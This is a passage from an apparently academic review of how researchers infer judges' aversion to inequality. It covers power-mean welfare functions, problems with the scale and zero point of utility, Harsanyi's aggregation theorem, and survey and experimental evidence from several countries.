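When e is above 1, α can be larger than e, even though some of the aversion to unequal incomes presumably comes from the diminishing value of money. A judge who is indifferent between incomes of (9, 1) and (1.8, 1.8) has e = 2. If utility is the square root of income, that judge's α is 3, because taking square roots reduces the ratio between the two people from nine to three, and the judge must be more averse to inequality to object as strongly to the smaller gap. The same answers also fit an α of 2 if utility equals income, and an α of 0 if the judge is a utilitarian who thinks the utility of income y is a constant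 minus 1/y.

Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that surveys about incomes cannot rigorously distinguish utilitarians from prioritarians. Surveys about health have the same limitation, because years of healthy life, like incomes, are not utilities.

### Scale, weights and the zero point

Showing judges utilities instead of incomes helps only if the utilities are on the right scale. Suppose an equal-weights utilitarian judge picks (9, 1) over (4, 4), but the researcher has recorded the second person's utilities at twice their true size. The recorded choice is then (9, 2) over (4, 8). A utilitarian who gave the second person half the first person's weight would make this choice, and would match the real judge on every other pair too.

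For any finite p except 0, a change of weight can hide a change of scale in this way. Multiplying one person's utility by k multiplies their term in the power mean by $k^p$, and dividing their weight by $k^p$ cancels it:

$$\frac{w}{k^p}\,(k u)^p = w\,u^p$$

Doubling a person's recorded utilities halves their apparent weight relative to everyone else's at p = 1 and doubles it at p = −1. All the weights then need rescaling so that they sum to one. Swapping the two people's utilities, which earlier distinguished an unequal weight from a low p, doesn't help here because the factor k stays with the person.

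At p = 0, the Nash case, the scale of each person's utility drops out, so a researcher can recover a judge's weights without a common unit of utility. At the minimum and the maximum, the weights have no effect, so they cannot compensate for differences in scale.

If the researcher imposes equal weights, the scale error distorts the estimate of p instead. Among equally weighted power means, only those with p above about 1.66 rank (9, 2) over (4, 8), so an ordinary utilitarian would appear to violate the transfer principle.

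The zero point matters as well. Suppose a judge is indifferent between the two outcomes of the running example, but the researcher doesn't know where the zero of the utility scale lies. Moving it changes the inferred p:

| Change to every utility | Outcomes that tie | Inferred p | Inferred α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 | (8, 0) and (3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| None | (9, 1) and (4, 4) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
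| Add 1 | (10, 2) and (5, 5) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Add 10 | (19, 11) and (14, 14) | −0.87 | 1.87 |

A utilitarian judge is the exception, because someone who is indifferent between (9, 1) and (5, 5) has p = 1 wherever the zero lies. So with a common unit but no known zero, a researcher can tell whether a judge is a utilitarian, but not how far a non-utilitarian judge departs from utilitarianism.

### Getting the utilities from somewhere else

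All of these problems call for information about utility that doesn't come from the judge's verdicts.

The most direct approach is to measure utility with a questionnaire, as life-satisfaction surveys do, and ask judges about distributions of life satisfaction. The researcher then doesn't need to know how utility varies with income, but has to assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in utility, that different people's answers are comparable, and usually that the scale's zero is meaningful. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. This increase provides a common unit if it is worth the same to everybody.

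Another approach is to estimate utility from choices under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's choices between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, we can assign numbers to the prizes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average number. Suppose someone is indifferent between a guaranteed income of 4 and a coin flip that pays 9 or 1. If we assign 3 to an income of 9 and 1 to an income of 1, then an income of 4 must get 2, so each number is the square root of the income. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest combining estimates of risk aversion with estimates of inequality aversion. In the formula above, risk aversion would supply c and inequality aversion would supply e.

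But choices under risk don't determine the scale or zero point of a person's utility. Adding 10 to all of these numbers, or doubling them, changes no choice between lotteries. The researcher still has to decide how one person's numbers compare with another's and what counts as a utility of zero, and the table shows how much the choice of zero can matter.

When the evidence consists of policies, it is hard to tell whether a government puts a household first because the household benefits more or because the government values it more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, model a household's priority as its welfare weight multiplied by the value of the policy's effects on it. They estimate the effects first, ideally from a randomised trial, and then look for the weights that would justify the ranking. This requires an exclusion restriction, meaning that at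 least one characteristic affects how much people benefit but not their welfare weight.

Suppose distance from a clinic is such a characteristic. Among equally poor families, those who live closer benefit more from a health grant. If the policy ranks them higher, benefits count in its ranking. If it also ranks a poor family that would gain 2 equal to a rich family that would gain 4, it gives the poor family twice the weight. Without a characteristic like this, a researcher could explain the whole ranking by welfare weights alone, with benefits playing no part.

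The restriction can fail without anyone noticing. In an example from Björkegren and colleagues, officials favour needy families, but the researcher's data do not record need directly. If needy families also spend more of a grant on food, the researcher may conclude that officials value food consumption and care about all families equally. Researchers who don't trust any exclusion restriction can assume some of the values, such as equal weights for all households, and estimate the rest. The curvature problem also remains. If the researcher treats utility as linear in consumption when it actually flattens out, a high estimated weight on the poor may partly reflect the diminishing value of money.

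The last approach is to learn a stakeholder model for each person from that person's own choices and use its predictions as the utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues used such models to get the utilities for their tests. A standard model of noisy choice can measure utility only relative to the noise in a person's answers. In the logistic version, someone who picks the better of two options 73% of the time gets a utility difference of 1 between them, and someone who picks it 95% of the time gets a difference of about 2.9. The second person may care nearly three times as much, or may just answer more carefully. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a constant to all of a person's utilities changes none of their predicted choices. A researcher can rescale everyone's utilities to the same range, but that assumes everyone has the same amount at stake.

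### Errors in the measured utilities

Even on the right scale, measured utilities contain errors, and an error in the worst-off person's utility changes the inferred p far more than the same error elsewhere. For example, a judge with p = −1 is indifferent between true utilities of (9, 1) and (1.8, 1.8). If the researcher records the 9 as 8.5 or 9.5, the inferred p moves by less than 0.02. If the researcher records the 1 as 1.5, the inferred p falls to about −3.8, and if the researcher records it as 0.5, p rises to about −0.16. These last two errors are equal and opposite, but the resulting estimates average about −2, not −1, so we shouldn't expect errors to cancel out in a large sample.

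Pardeshi and colleagues' corrections for noise deal with mistakes in the judge's answers, not errors in the researcher's measurements of utility. If the researcher mismeasures the utilities, a judge who is perfectly consistent about the true ones will look inconsistent, and the fitted model may treat the measurement errors as the judge's mistakes.

Björkegren and colleagues face a similar problem because they estimate the benefits before the weights. They warn that noisy benefit estimates can shrink the estimated weights towards zero or bias them in other ways. To check for this, they use simulation extrapolation: they add increasing amounts of noise to the data, record how the estimated weights change, and extrapolate back to what the weights would be with no noise. The correction made little difference in their study of PROGRESA, a Mexican cash-transfer programme, which is reassuring for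 that study. But the method requires knowing roughly how large the errors are, which is much harder for a life-satisfaction score than for a statistical estimate with a standard error.

### Are utilities derived from risk the right ones to combine?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that choices under risk determine both the utilities and the welfare function. His Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. Society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights are positive.

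Suppose the utilities in the running example are of this kind. A coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the flip and (5, 5) for certain, and society must be indifferent too. The axioms also imply that the flip's value to society is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If society treats the two people alike, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good, so each is as good as (5, 5), as utilitarianism implies. A Nash judge prefers (5, 5) to either unequal outcome, and so has to violate one of the conditions. For a judge who meets them all, p is 1 and only the weights are left to infer.

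Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are numbers that predict choices between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason why they should measure how well off people are. The person who is indifferent between an income of 4 and a coin flip for 9 or 1 might have welfare proportional to income and simply dislike risk. Harsanyi's society would then be adding up the square roots of people's welfare, as a prioritarian with α = 0.5 does.

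Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that this criticism, which he had earlier formalized, treats expected utility theory as purely ordinal. On this reading, the theory concerns which lottery a person prefers, and any increasing transformation of the person's utilities can represent the same preferences. Most transformations are less convenient, though, because a lottery's utility is no longer the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse replied with arguments from measurement theory. Weymark concedes that they identified a feature of the theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it gives a compelling normative reason to treat utility as cardinal.

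Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen by starting with a classical utilitarian who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's welfare, measured in whatever way utilitarians think best. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently, both sums can give the same ranking only if each person's welfare is a linear rescaling of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Any other observer who meets the conditions must therefore maximise a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

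This improves on merely asserting that the two measures agree, but it depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries. If somebody's welfare is proportional to income and they still dislike risk, then by the same proof no utilitarian who adds up welfare can rank lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The assumption therefore excludes the kind of person who motivates Sen's objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that they know of no utilitarian who would reject the assumption as irrelevant to utilitarianism, and that the serious way to avoid the conclusion is to reject Harsanyi's conditions. Peter Diamond did so in 1967, arguing that a society might reasonably prefer the coin flip to either of its outcomes because the flip gives both people a fair chance.

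In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats the dispute as largely about words. Greaves suggests that before decision theory, "well-being" had no definite scale, much as "mass" in Newton's physics didn't distinguish between two quantities that relativity later separated. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, and there was no prior fact about the scale for him to get wrong. Greaves finds only three candidates for a scale that doesn't rely on risk. The first counts the distinct levels of happiness between two states, which works only if there are finitely many. The second would use a physical quantity that determines happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron, if neuroscience finds one. The third adds up the separate contributions of things like health and housing, and requires the value of each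 not to depend on the others, which seems implausible.

If Greaves is right, the question of whether a judge is a utilitarian or a prioritarian may have no answer until somebody chooses a scale for welfare. The judge who is indifferent between incomes of (9, 1) and (4, 4) has α = 0 if we measure welfare by the risk preferences in the example, and α = 0.5 if we measure it by income. An estimate of α is hard to interpret unless the study reports how it measured utility.

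## Questionnaires that test basic principles of welfare comparison

A judge's answers about incomes can show whether the judge might be a utilitarian or a prioritarian, but not which. If extra money does less for people who already have more, both should approve of a transfer from a richer to a poorer person. A judge who rejects such a transfer therefore either fits neither theory or is considering something besides each person's own income.

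In *Thinking about Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1999) tested whether students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv agreed with principles like this one. The students read about an invented country, Alfaland, whose inhabitants are identical except for their incomes. Two economic programmes would produce different lists of five incomes. Each student circled the programme they thought would make the community better off, or circled both if they seemed equally good. After a series of these choices, students read the same principles stated in words and could change their earlier answers, but few wanted to.

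Among 620 students, 47% agreed with the transfer principle when it was presented in numbers and 33% when it was presented in words. For monotonicity, the principle that the community is better off if one person's income rises and nobody's falls, agreement was 54% in numbers and 55% in words.

Students did not object to all transfers. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that almost everybody approved of moving income from the richest person to the poorest. The disagreement was over items like this one:

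- Programme A: (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)
- Programme B: (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

Transferring one unit from the third person to the second turns A into B. With equal weights, a power mean ranks B higher if p is below 1, ranks the two equally if p is 1 (the average), and ranks A higher if p is above 1. Yet large groups of students, more women than men, did not see B as an improvement.

### Leaving the poorest person behind

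The usual explanation is that these students focused on the poorest person. That person's income is 1 under both A and B, but it is 3 units below the next person's under A and 4 units below under B. Someone who thinks that being further behind the others makes a person worse off may therefore prefer A.

This conflicts with separability, one of the axioms behind the power means. In an additive function, the terms for the incomes of 1, 10 and 13 cancel out, so the verdict depends only on whether (5, 6) is better than (4, 7). If a judge would approve of that change in a society of two but not in Alfaland, the judge's preferences can't be represented by an additive function of incomes, which most estimates of α assume.

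The judge's welfare function could still be additive in utilities. Suppose each person's utility is their income minus a fifth of the gap between them and the next person up. The utilities are then (0.4, 3.4, 6.4, 9.4, 13) under A and (0.2, 4.8, 5.2, 9.4, 13) under B. A Nash judge multiplies these utilities and prefers A by a wide margin. A researcher who treated the incomes as utilities would infer a p above 1, which implies a taste for inequality, even though the judge's p is 0.

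The same explanation works for monotonicity, which respondents mostly rejected when one of the higher incomes rose. If a rise at the top makes poorer people feel worse off, somebody does lose. But this can't fully explain the responses. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite a 1978 study by McClelland and Rohrbaugh that stated the question in terms of utility and still found limited support for the principle. They also describe a survey in which Weinzierl gave Americans figures for both income and well-being. One person's well-being was lower in a way that suggested envy, and about half the respondents did not accept this as a reason to compensate that person.

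### Rankings with real money

Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, tested similar principles with payments. Their 252 students at the University of Hannover each ranked twelve lists of five annual incomes, without ties. The experiment had four versions, which differed mainly in whose money was at stake. In one, 66 students ranked the lists as social planners. The experimenters picked one planner at random, then picked five other students and two of the lists. The five students received the incomes from whichever list the planner had ranked higher, divided by 1,000 (up to €125 each), and the planner received nothing.

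One list Pareto-dominates another if it gives at least as much at every rank, from poorest to richest, and more at some rank. The planners ranked the dominating list higher in 82.5% of cases but followed the transfer principle in only 61.6%. Students who ranked the lists for their own benefit, without knowing which income they would get, followed the two principles in 91.8% and 57.8% of cases. Students could not rank lists as tied, so random rankings would satisfy either principle about half the time. About 60% is therefore weak support for the transfer principle, though some of the violations may come from students who cared only about total income and ordered lists with equal totals arbitrarily.

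Seven of the lists had the same average income, €30,000. On average, the planners ranked (20, 25, 30, 35, 40), in thousands of euros, first among these and complete equality fifth. No power mean gives this ranking, because complete equality comes first if p is below 1 and last if p is above 1. However, the ranking averages many people's answers, so it could result from a mixture of egalitarians and their opponents. The average scores of the top five lists were also close.

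Traub and colleagues attribute most violations of Pareto dominance to mistakes, since students made them about as often when the dominating list was more equal as when it was less equal. They suspect that many violations of the transfer principle occurred because students cared about fair procedures and were content to let chance decide who gets what. They also mention a slight liking for inequality, and Amiel and Cowell's suggestion that people look at the whole distribution.

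Monotonicity did much better in this experiment than in the questionnaires, partly because questionnaire respondents objected mainly to gains near the top, and no pair in the experiment consisted of such a gain alone. In all fifteen pairs with a dominating list, that list was one of the two in which the poorest person gets €35,000, and the poorest person in the other list got at most €30,000.

Another reason, Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest, is that people in a laboratory generally assume the aim is to earn as much money as possible. They also review a paid experiment by Beckman and colleagues in which participants behind a veil of ignorance rejected Pareto improvements in only about 10% of comparisons. But those participants had a selfish reason to accept the improvements, because any of the higher payoffs might have been theirs. Neither experiment shows that the questionnaire respondents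 were confused about monotonicity.

### Weights that depend on rank

In *Distributional orderings and the transfer principle* (1996), Amiel and Cowell had already argued that early work by Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton left room for several versions of the transfer principle. The version that economists adopted around 1970 may not match how people see inequality. Chateauneuf and Moyes later proposed weaker versions. Under one, a transfer reduces inequality only if everybody poorer than the recipient gains at least as much as the recipient. The step from A to B in Alfaland fails this test because the poorest person gains nothing.

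Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested these versions in a web experiment with 1,028 people, chosen to represent the French population. Each participant compared 40 pairs of five-person income lists with equal totals and said which list was less unequal. Four further questions checked their understanding by comparing an unequal list with one that gave everybody the same. Only 448 participants got all four right. Their answers to the other questions depended on who took part in the transfer:

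| Transfer | Reduces inequality | Increases inequality | Equivalent or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| To the poorest, but not from the richest | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| From the richest, but not to the poorest | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Between people in the middle | 39% | 18% | 42% |

The last row is the Alfaland case. Fewer than one in five answers were that the transfer made things more unequal, and the most common answer was that the lists were equivalent or that the participant couldn't decide. If Alfaland respondents felt the same way, many of those who didn't endorse the transfer had no objection to it, and concern about the poorest person being left behind explains only some of the answers. Misunderstanding probably explains some of them too. Across all types of transfer, acceptance was 38% in the full sample and 52% among the 448.

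Aymeric and Magdalou then fitted two welfare functions to each of these 448 people. One was the additive function with a single exponent. The other was the extended Gini function, which weights people by rank. With incomes ordered from the poorest, $x_1$, to the richest, $x_n$, it is

$$W(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^{\eta} - \left(\frac{n-i}{n}\right)^{\eta}\right]x_i$$

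At η = 1, this is the average. At η = 2, it is the function behind the Gini index, the most widely used measure of income inequality. The weights for five people, from poorest to richest, are then 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25. A higher η puts more weight on the poorest.

The extended Gini function fitted better than the additive model for about 70% of participants, and both models had one main parameter to estimate. The median η was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the fitting algorithm, so the ordinary Gini function, which has η = 2, describes the median participant closely. The additive model was less stable. Its median α over incomes was 0.31 under one algorithm and 0.74 under the other, which failed to converge for about a fifth of participants.

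Every transfer from richer to poorer still raises the Gini function's score, because its weights fall steadily from the poorest person to the richest. It gives Alfaland's programme A a score of 4.6 and B a score of 4.68. Describing somebody who prefers A requires weights that don't fall steadily. With weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from poorest to richest, A scores 4.6 and B scores 4.5, while a transfer of one unit from the richest person to the poorest would raise A's score to 5. No power mean can both rank A above B and rise with that transfer.

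When Aymeric and Magdalou let the weights take any pattern, only 10% or 36% of participants, depending on the algorithm, had weights that satisfied the transfer principle. The median weights were nevertheless close to those of the Gini function, but the researchers took the median separately at each point of the weighting curve, so the resulting curve need not match any participant's. Participants also differed widely in the version with one parameter. Under one algorithm, the middle half of the estimates of η ran from 1.31 to 6.31, which means that the poorest of five people gets between 25% and 76% of the weight.

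This result is also limited as a basis for a welfare function because participants only compared lists with equal totals. The Gini function values a society at its average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index, which implies a specific exchange rate between total income and equality. The experiment did not test that exchange rate or monotonicity.

### Aversion that depends on how well off the group is

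The triage criterion in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* drops a different axiom, scale invariance. Hospital guidelines normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a disaster the goal is to save as many lives as possible.

A simple rule that switches between these criteria can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and a ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it, so the possible outcomes are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 1). A planner measures welfare by the average if welfare is below 0.3 (a crisis) and by the minimum otherwise. If the planner assumes a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the average is 0.55, which is above the crisis threshold. If the planner assumes normal conditions, the weaker patient gets it and the minimum is 0.2, which is below the threshold.

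The proposed solution is to require that the level of welfare used to choose the criterion equals the level that the criterion then produces. In the paper's simplest version, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and welfare v solves

$$v = (1-v)\times\text{average} + v\times\text{minimum}$$

The minimum therefore counts for more as the group becomes better off. If we divide the utilities in the running example by ten, (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.36 and (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4, so the equal outcome ranks higher. If we divide by ten again, (0.09, 0.01) scores 0.048 and (0.04, 0.04) scores 0.04, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. A researcher fitting a power mean would infer that p is below 0.5 from the first comparison and above 0.5 from the second.

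The model can also do the opposite and give more priority to the worst-off as welfare falls. That might suit a vaccination campaign that protects the most vulnerable first and later aims for efficiency. Imposing both conditions at once brings back scale invariance, with constant aversion to inequality.

This is a theory rather than a finding about what people believe, but one of its implications matches the French data. The step from A to B in Alfaland changes neither the average nor the minimum, so a criterion based on those two numbers rates the programmes as equally good, much as many participants did with transfers in the middle. But the criterion also treats a transfer from the richest person to somebody in the middle as neutral, while half of the answers from the 448 respondents said that such a transfer reduces inequality. The model also keeps monotonicity, so it can't represent people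 who object to gains at the top.

### Fitting a power mean when people reject its axioms

A researcher can fit a power mean to any set of answers and get a value of p, even if the respondents reject the axioms behind the family. That value may then depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a respondent approves of every transfer to the poorest person and refuses every transfer between people in the middle. If 70% of the questions are about the poorest person, the best fit is a p below 1, which mispredicts the other 30% of the answers. If only 30% are about the poorest person, the best fit is a p above 1, and the researcher would report that the same respondent likes inequality.

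Even the best power mean is wrong 30% of the time here, and it can do worse if the mix of questions changes. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the learning guarantees only ensure a function nearly as good as the best power mean.

Choices about two people do not reveal the problem, because there is no unaffected third person who could be left behind. Many laboratory estimates come from such choices, and Schokkaert and Tarroux warn that extending them to larger groups is tricky. A p estimated this way may summarise how a judge trades one person's gain against another's loss, but it could mispredict the judge's view of a tax reform that helps the second-poorest fifth of the population and leaves the poorest fifth where it was. A researcher can check for this by asking the judge to choose between (4, 7) and (5, 6), then repeating the choice with a third person added who has 1 in both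 outcomes. If the judge's answer changes, no value of p over those incomes fits both choices.

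## Surveys that measure aversion to inequality

Many researchers assume the power-mean family and ask people only how averse to inequality they are. Each survey produces a value of α. In one country, the value for the same respondents ranged from below 0.5 to above 3, depending on how researchers asked the question.

### Asking directly about life satisfaction

In August 2025, Layard and Oparina had the polling company YouGov survey 2,068 people chosen to represent UK adults. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then read how the rest of the country tends to answer and that limited budgets force policymakers to decide whom to help. For the main question, they judged directly how valuable it is "to help someone improve their life satisfaction by 1 point", depending on where that person starts. Layard and Oparina fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100 units, and respondents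 moved a dial between 0 and 100 for each of the seven steps above it. The steps begin at 2 because only about 1% of people in the UK report anything lower, which makes those lives hard to imagine.

| Step | Median answer | Mean answer | A judge with α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 76 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 70 | 64 |
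| 6 to 7 | 69 | 65 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 58 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 46 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina's main estimate of α is 0.48. They regress the logarithm of each answer on the logarithm of the starting level, and α is the slope with its sign reversed. The medians in the table for starting levels 3 and 9 give about the same value. As the starting level triples, the median falls from 83 to 49, a ratio of 1.69, which is also 3 to the power 0.48. The fit is looser between those levels, where the medians fall in nearly a straight line. A judge with α = 0.48 would value the step from 6 to 7 ten points lower than the median respondent did.

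Layard and Oparina say that the median respondent values a gain for the least satisfied about twice as much as one for the most satisfied. That ratio relies on the value of 100 that the researchers supplied. Between the lowest and highest steps that respondents themselves rated, the ratio is 1.7.

The estimate also depends on how the answers are analyzed. The 0.48 comes from median regression, which fits a line through the median answers. Ordinary least squares, which fits the mean, gives 0.62, because some respondents are far more averse to inequality than the rest. Whether the median or the mean should count as the public's view is a question about how to combine people's judgments. Including the fixed step lowers the median estimate from 0.48 to 0.39. Layard and Oparina also dropped 353 answers of zero, because zero has no logarithm, and putting only these back lowers the median estimate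 from 0.48 to 0.42. This drop is odd, because a zero for a step near the top should indicate strong aversion to inequality, so some of the zeros may have been given without much thought.

To show the effect of the weights, Layard and Oparina imagine two policies with the same cost. Policy A moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and policy B moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. If every point counts the same, B is better. With the median weights, A scores 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 and B scores 1,500 × 50 = 75,000, so A is better. A is better for any α above 0.29, and all the estimates in the last paragraph are higher.

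### Confused respondents and contented ones

After the main question, 21% of respondents said it had made no sense to them at all. Their α was −0.10, compared with 0.61 for the 27% who said it made complete sense. Similarly, α was −0.09 for the 16% who found the task very difficult and 0.51 for those who found it very easy. People who struggled tended to give every step the same value. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate how much the public cares about inequality.

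That is plausible if the flat answers came from people who gave up. But a utilitarian would also give flat answers, and might well say that it makes no sense to ask whose point is worth more. Researchers also can't drop everyone who was confused. Respondents with more education found the question clearer, so the remaining sample would no longer represent the country.

Respondents who are satisfied with their own lives care less about inequality in satisfaction. α is 0.57 among people who rate their lives 3 or 4 and 0.53 at 7, then falls to 0.32 at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. Layard and Oparina compare this with findings that richer people are less averse to income inequality. Self-interest is a poor explanation because people at 10 have the lowest α, yet they have no further gain to make on this scale. In the same survey, respondents from households with at least £60,000 a year had a higher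 α (0.54) than those with less than £20,000 (0.44). Part of the pattern could come from how people use scales, since somebody who picks the top of one scale may pick the top of the next, and turning every dial to 100 gives an α of zero.

Some of the other differences between groups depend on the estimation method. Median regression gives an α of 0.55 for people under 35 and 0.36 for people aged 55 and over. Least squares gives 0.67 and 0.61, and the age difference is no longer statistically significant.

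### Gambles over the same scale

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used the same 0-to-10 scale and found much stronger aversion. They had 300 UK adults read descriptions of five lives. The best belonged to someone with a job they love, close family and friends, and sport almost every day. The worst belonged to someone physically unable to work or visit friends, who always feels lonely and often struggles to pay the bills. The median ratings of the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

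Participants then imagined being a policymaker choosing between two policies. The first gave everybody the same life, for example the one rated 6. The second gave some people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. The choice would also affect the participants, who did not know whether they would gain or lose. Initially, half the population would lose under the second policy. If a participant rejected it, the researchers offered it again with 1 loser in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in a million.

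In gambles between neighbouring lives, excluding death, the median participant refused a 1 in 5 chance of losing but accepted a 1 in 10 chance. Cooper and colleagues place the point of indifference between the two, at about 1 in 7, or six winners for every loser. A two-point loss therefore counts about six times as much as a two-point gain.

These ratios multiply along the scale. When Cooper and colleagues average each participant's answers over the gambles, the median ratio is 4, so each two-point step is worth a quarter of the step below it. The step from 8 to 10 is therefore worth 1/64 of the step from 2 to 4, or about 2 if the lower step is worth 100. Layard and Oparina, who make this comparison, also obtained figures of 7.4 and 12.8 from Cooper for other ways of averaging. Their own respondents valued the upper step at more than 50. In the power-mean family, values between 2 and 13 correspond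 to an α of very roughly 1.8 to 3.5.

One reason for the gap may be that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. Cooper and colleagues checked this by applying a correction from earlier research, which treats one in a million as about one in 500. Their measure was the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, participants would find as good as the UK's actual distribution, which has a mean of 7.45. Without the correction, the lowest such level was 1.76 points below the mean. With it, the lowest was 0.74 points below. This change is substantial, but the correction is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured how people weight probabilities below one in a hundred. The figure of 12.8 also already includes a correction of this kind and is still far below 50.

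Fear of being among the losers doesn't fully explain these results either. Participants also faced gambles over their own lives, framed as medical decisions, where the median ratio was only 2.2. In the gambles without death, 73% were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the unequal policy harms somebody. Layard and Oparina's respondents only chose whom to help, so nobody ended up worse off. A participant who believes that governments shouldn't harm some people to help others will refuse Cooper and colleagues' gambles even with a low α.

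### Two questions for the same Finns

The results of two British surveys may differ because the people were different or because the questions were. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, asked the same people two kinds of question about income. They mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns in 2006. About 45% replied, and the researchers reweighted the answers to match the population.

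In the leaky-bucket question, respondents considered a higher tax on people with more than €3,300 a month to benefit people with less than €800. High earners might work less, and administration would use up some of the money, so in one version, for each €100 paid, "only 25 EUR can be spent for the benefit of low-income earners". Someone with an α of 1 over income should be roughly indifferent to that version. For the other versions, the corresponding α was 0.5, 2 or 3.

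The second question asked respondents to imagine wage negotiations with two possible outcomes. Under the first, a low earner gets €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480, which was close to the real Finnish distribution. Under the second, "Income differences rise and the average income is increased". In the version for α = 1, the three wages become €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190.

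| α built into the question | What reaches the poor from each €100 | Favour the transfer | Prefer the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | 71.7% |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | 58.2% |

More people opposed the transfer than favoured it even when half the money reached the recipients, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median α below 0.5. But most respondents preferred the more equal wages in every version of the wage question, which puts the median above 3. In the last version, 58% rejected the less equal wages even though the low earner would lose only €30 a month and the average earner would gain €240.

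The α labels on the wage question look about 1 too low, which would make the true gap larger. In the version above, the geometric mean of the three wages is €2,578 under the unequal option and €2,338 under the equal one, so a judge with α = 1 would prefer the unequal wages instead of being indifferent. This seems to be because Pirttilä and Uusitalo raised the median wage by 10%, whereas their formula calls for raising the mean.

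The table also shows that support for the transfer fell by only six points as the amount reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50. Many respondents must have been judging the tax rather than the exchange rate from which the researchers calculate α. The answers to the two questions were also almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.08), and 63% of those who opposed the transfer preferred the more equal wages.

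### Why the answers differ

Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that respondents may favour whatever arrangement already exists. The tax would change an unequal situation, while the wage question describes the more equal wages first and says that differences would then rise. This fits the Finnish answers, but as Schokkaert and Tarroux point out, it can't be the whole explanation, because studies with other formulations find a similar gap. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite two experiments with students. In one, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn asked leaky-bucket questions and found a median α between 0.1 and 0.2. In the other, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman had students compare imaginary societies and found a median between 1 and 2.

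The cost of taxation seems unlikely to explain why answers to the two questions differ. The leaky-bucket question states this cost, while the wage question leaves respondents to work out what equality costs, but support for the transfer did not collapse even when 98.5% of the money was lost. Pirttilä and Uusitalo also suspect that Finns support fair wages but not unconditional payments to people who don't work. Respondents who blamed the poor for their poverty were less likely to support the transfer. They also tended to be less supportive of equal wages, by nearly as much, though this second result narrowly misses statistical significance. Because this attitude seems to lower support on both questions, it can't explain much of the difference between them.

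The last explanation Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest is distrust of government. In American experiments by Kuziemko and others, learning about rising inequality made people more concerned about it but barely increased their support for redistributive policies. A wage agreement doesn't require people to trust the government with the money. The idea is reasonable, but the Finnish results include no measure of trust. Layard and Oparina's survey also counts somewhat against this explanation and the one about taxation, because it mentioned no tax and still produced a low α.

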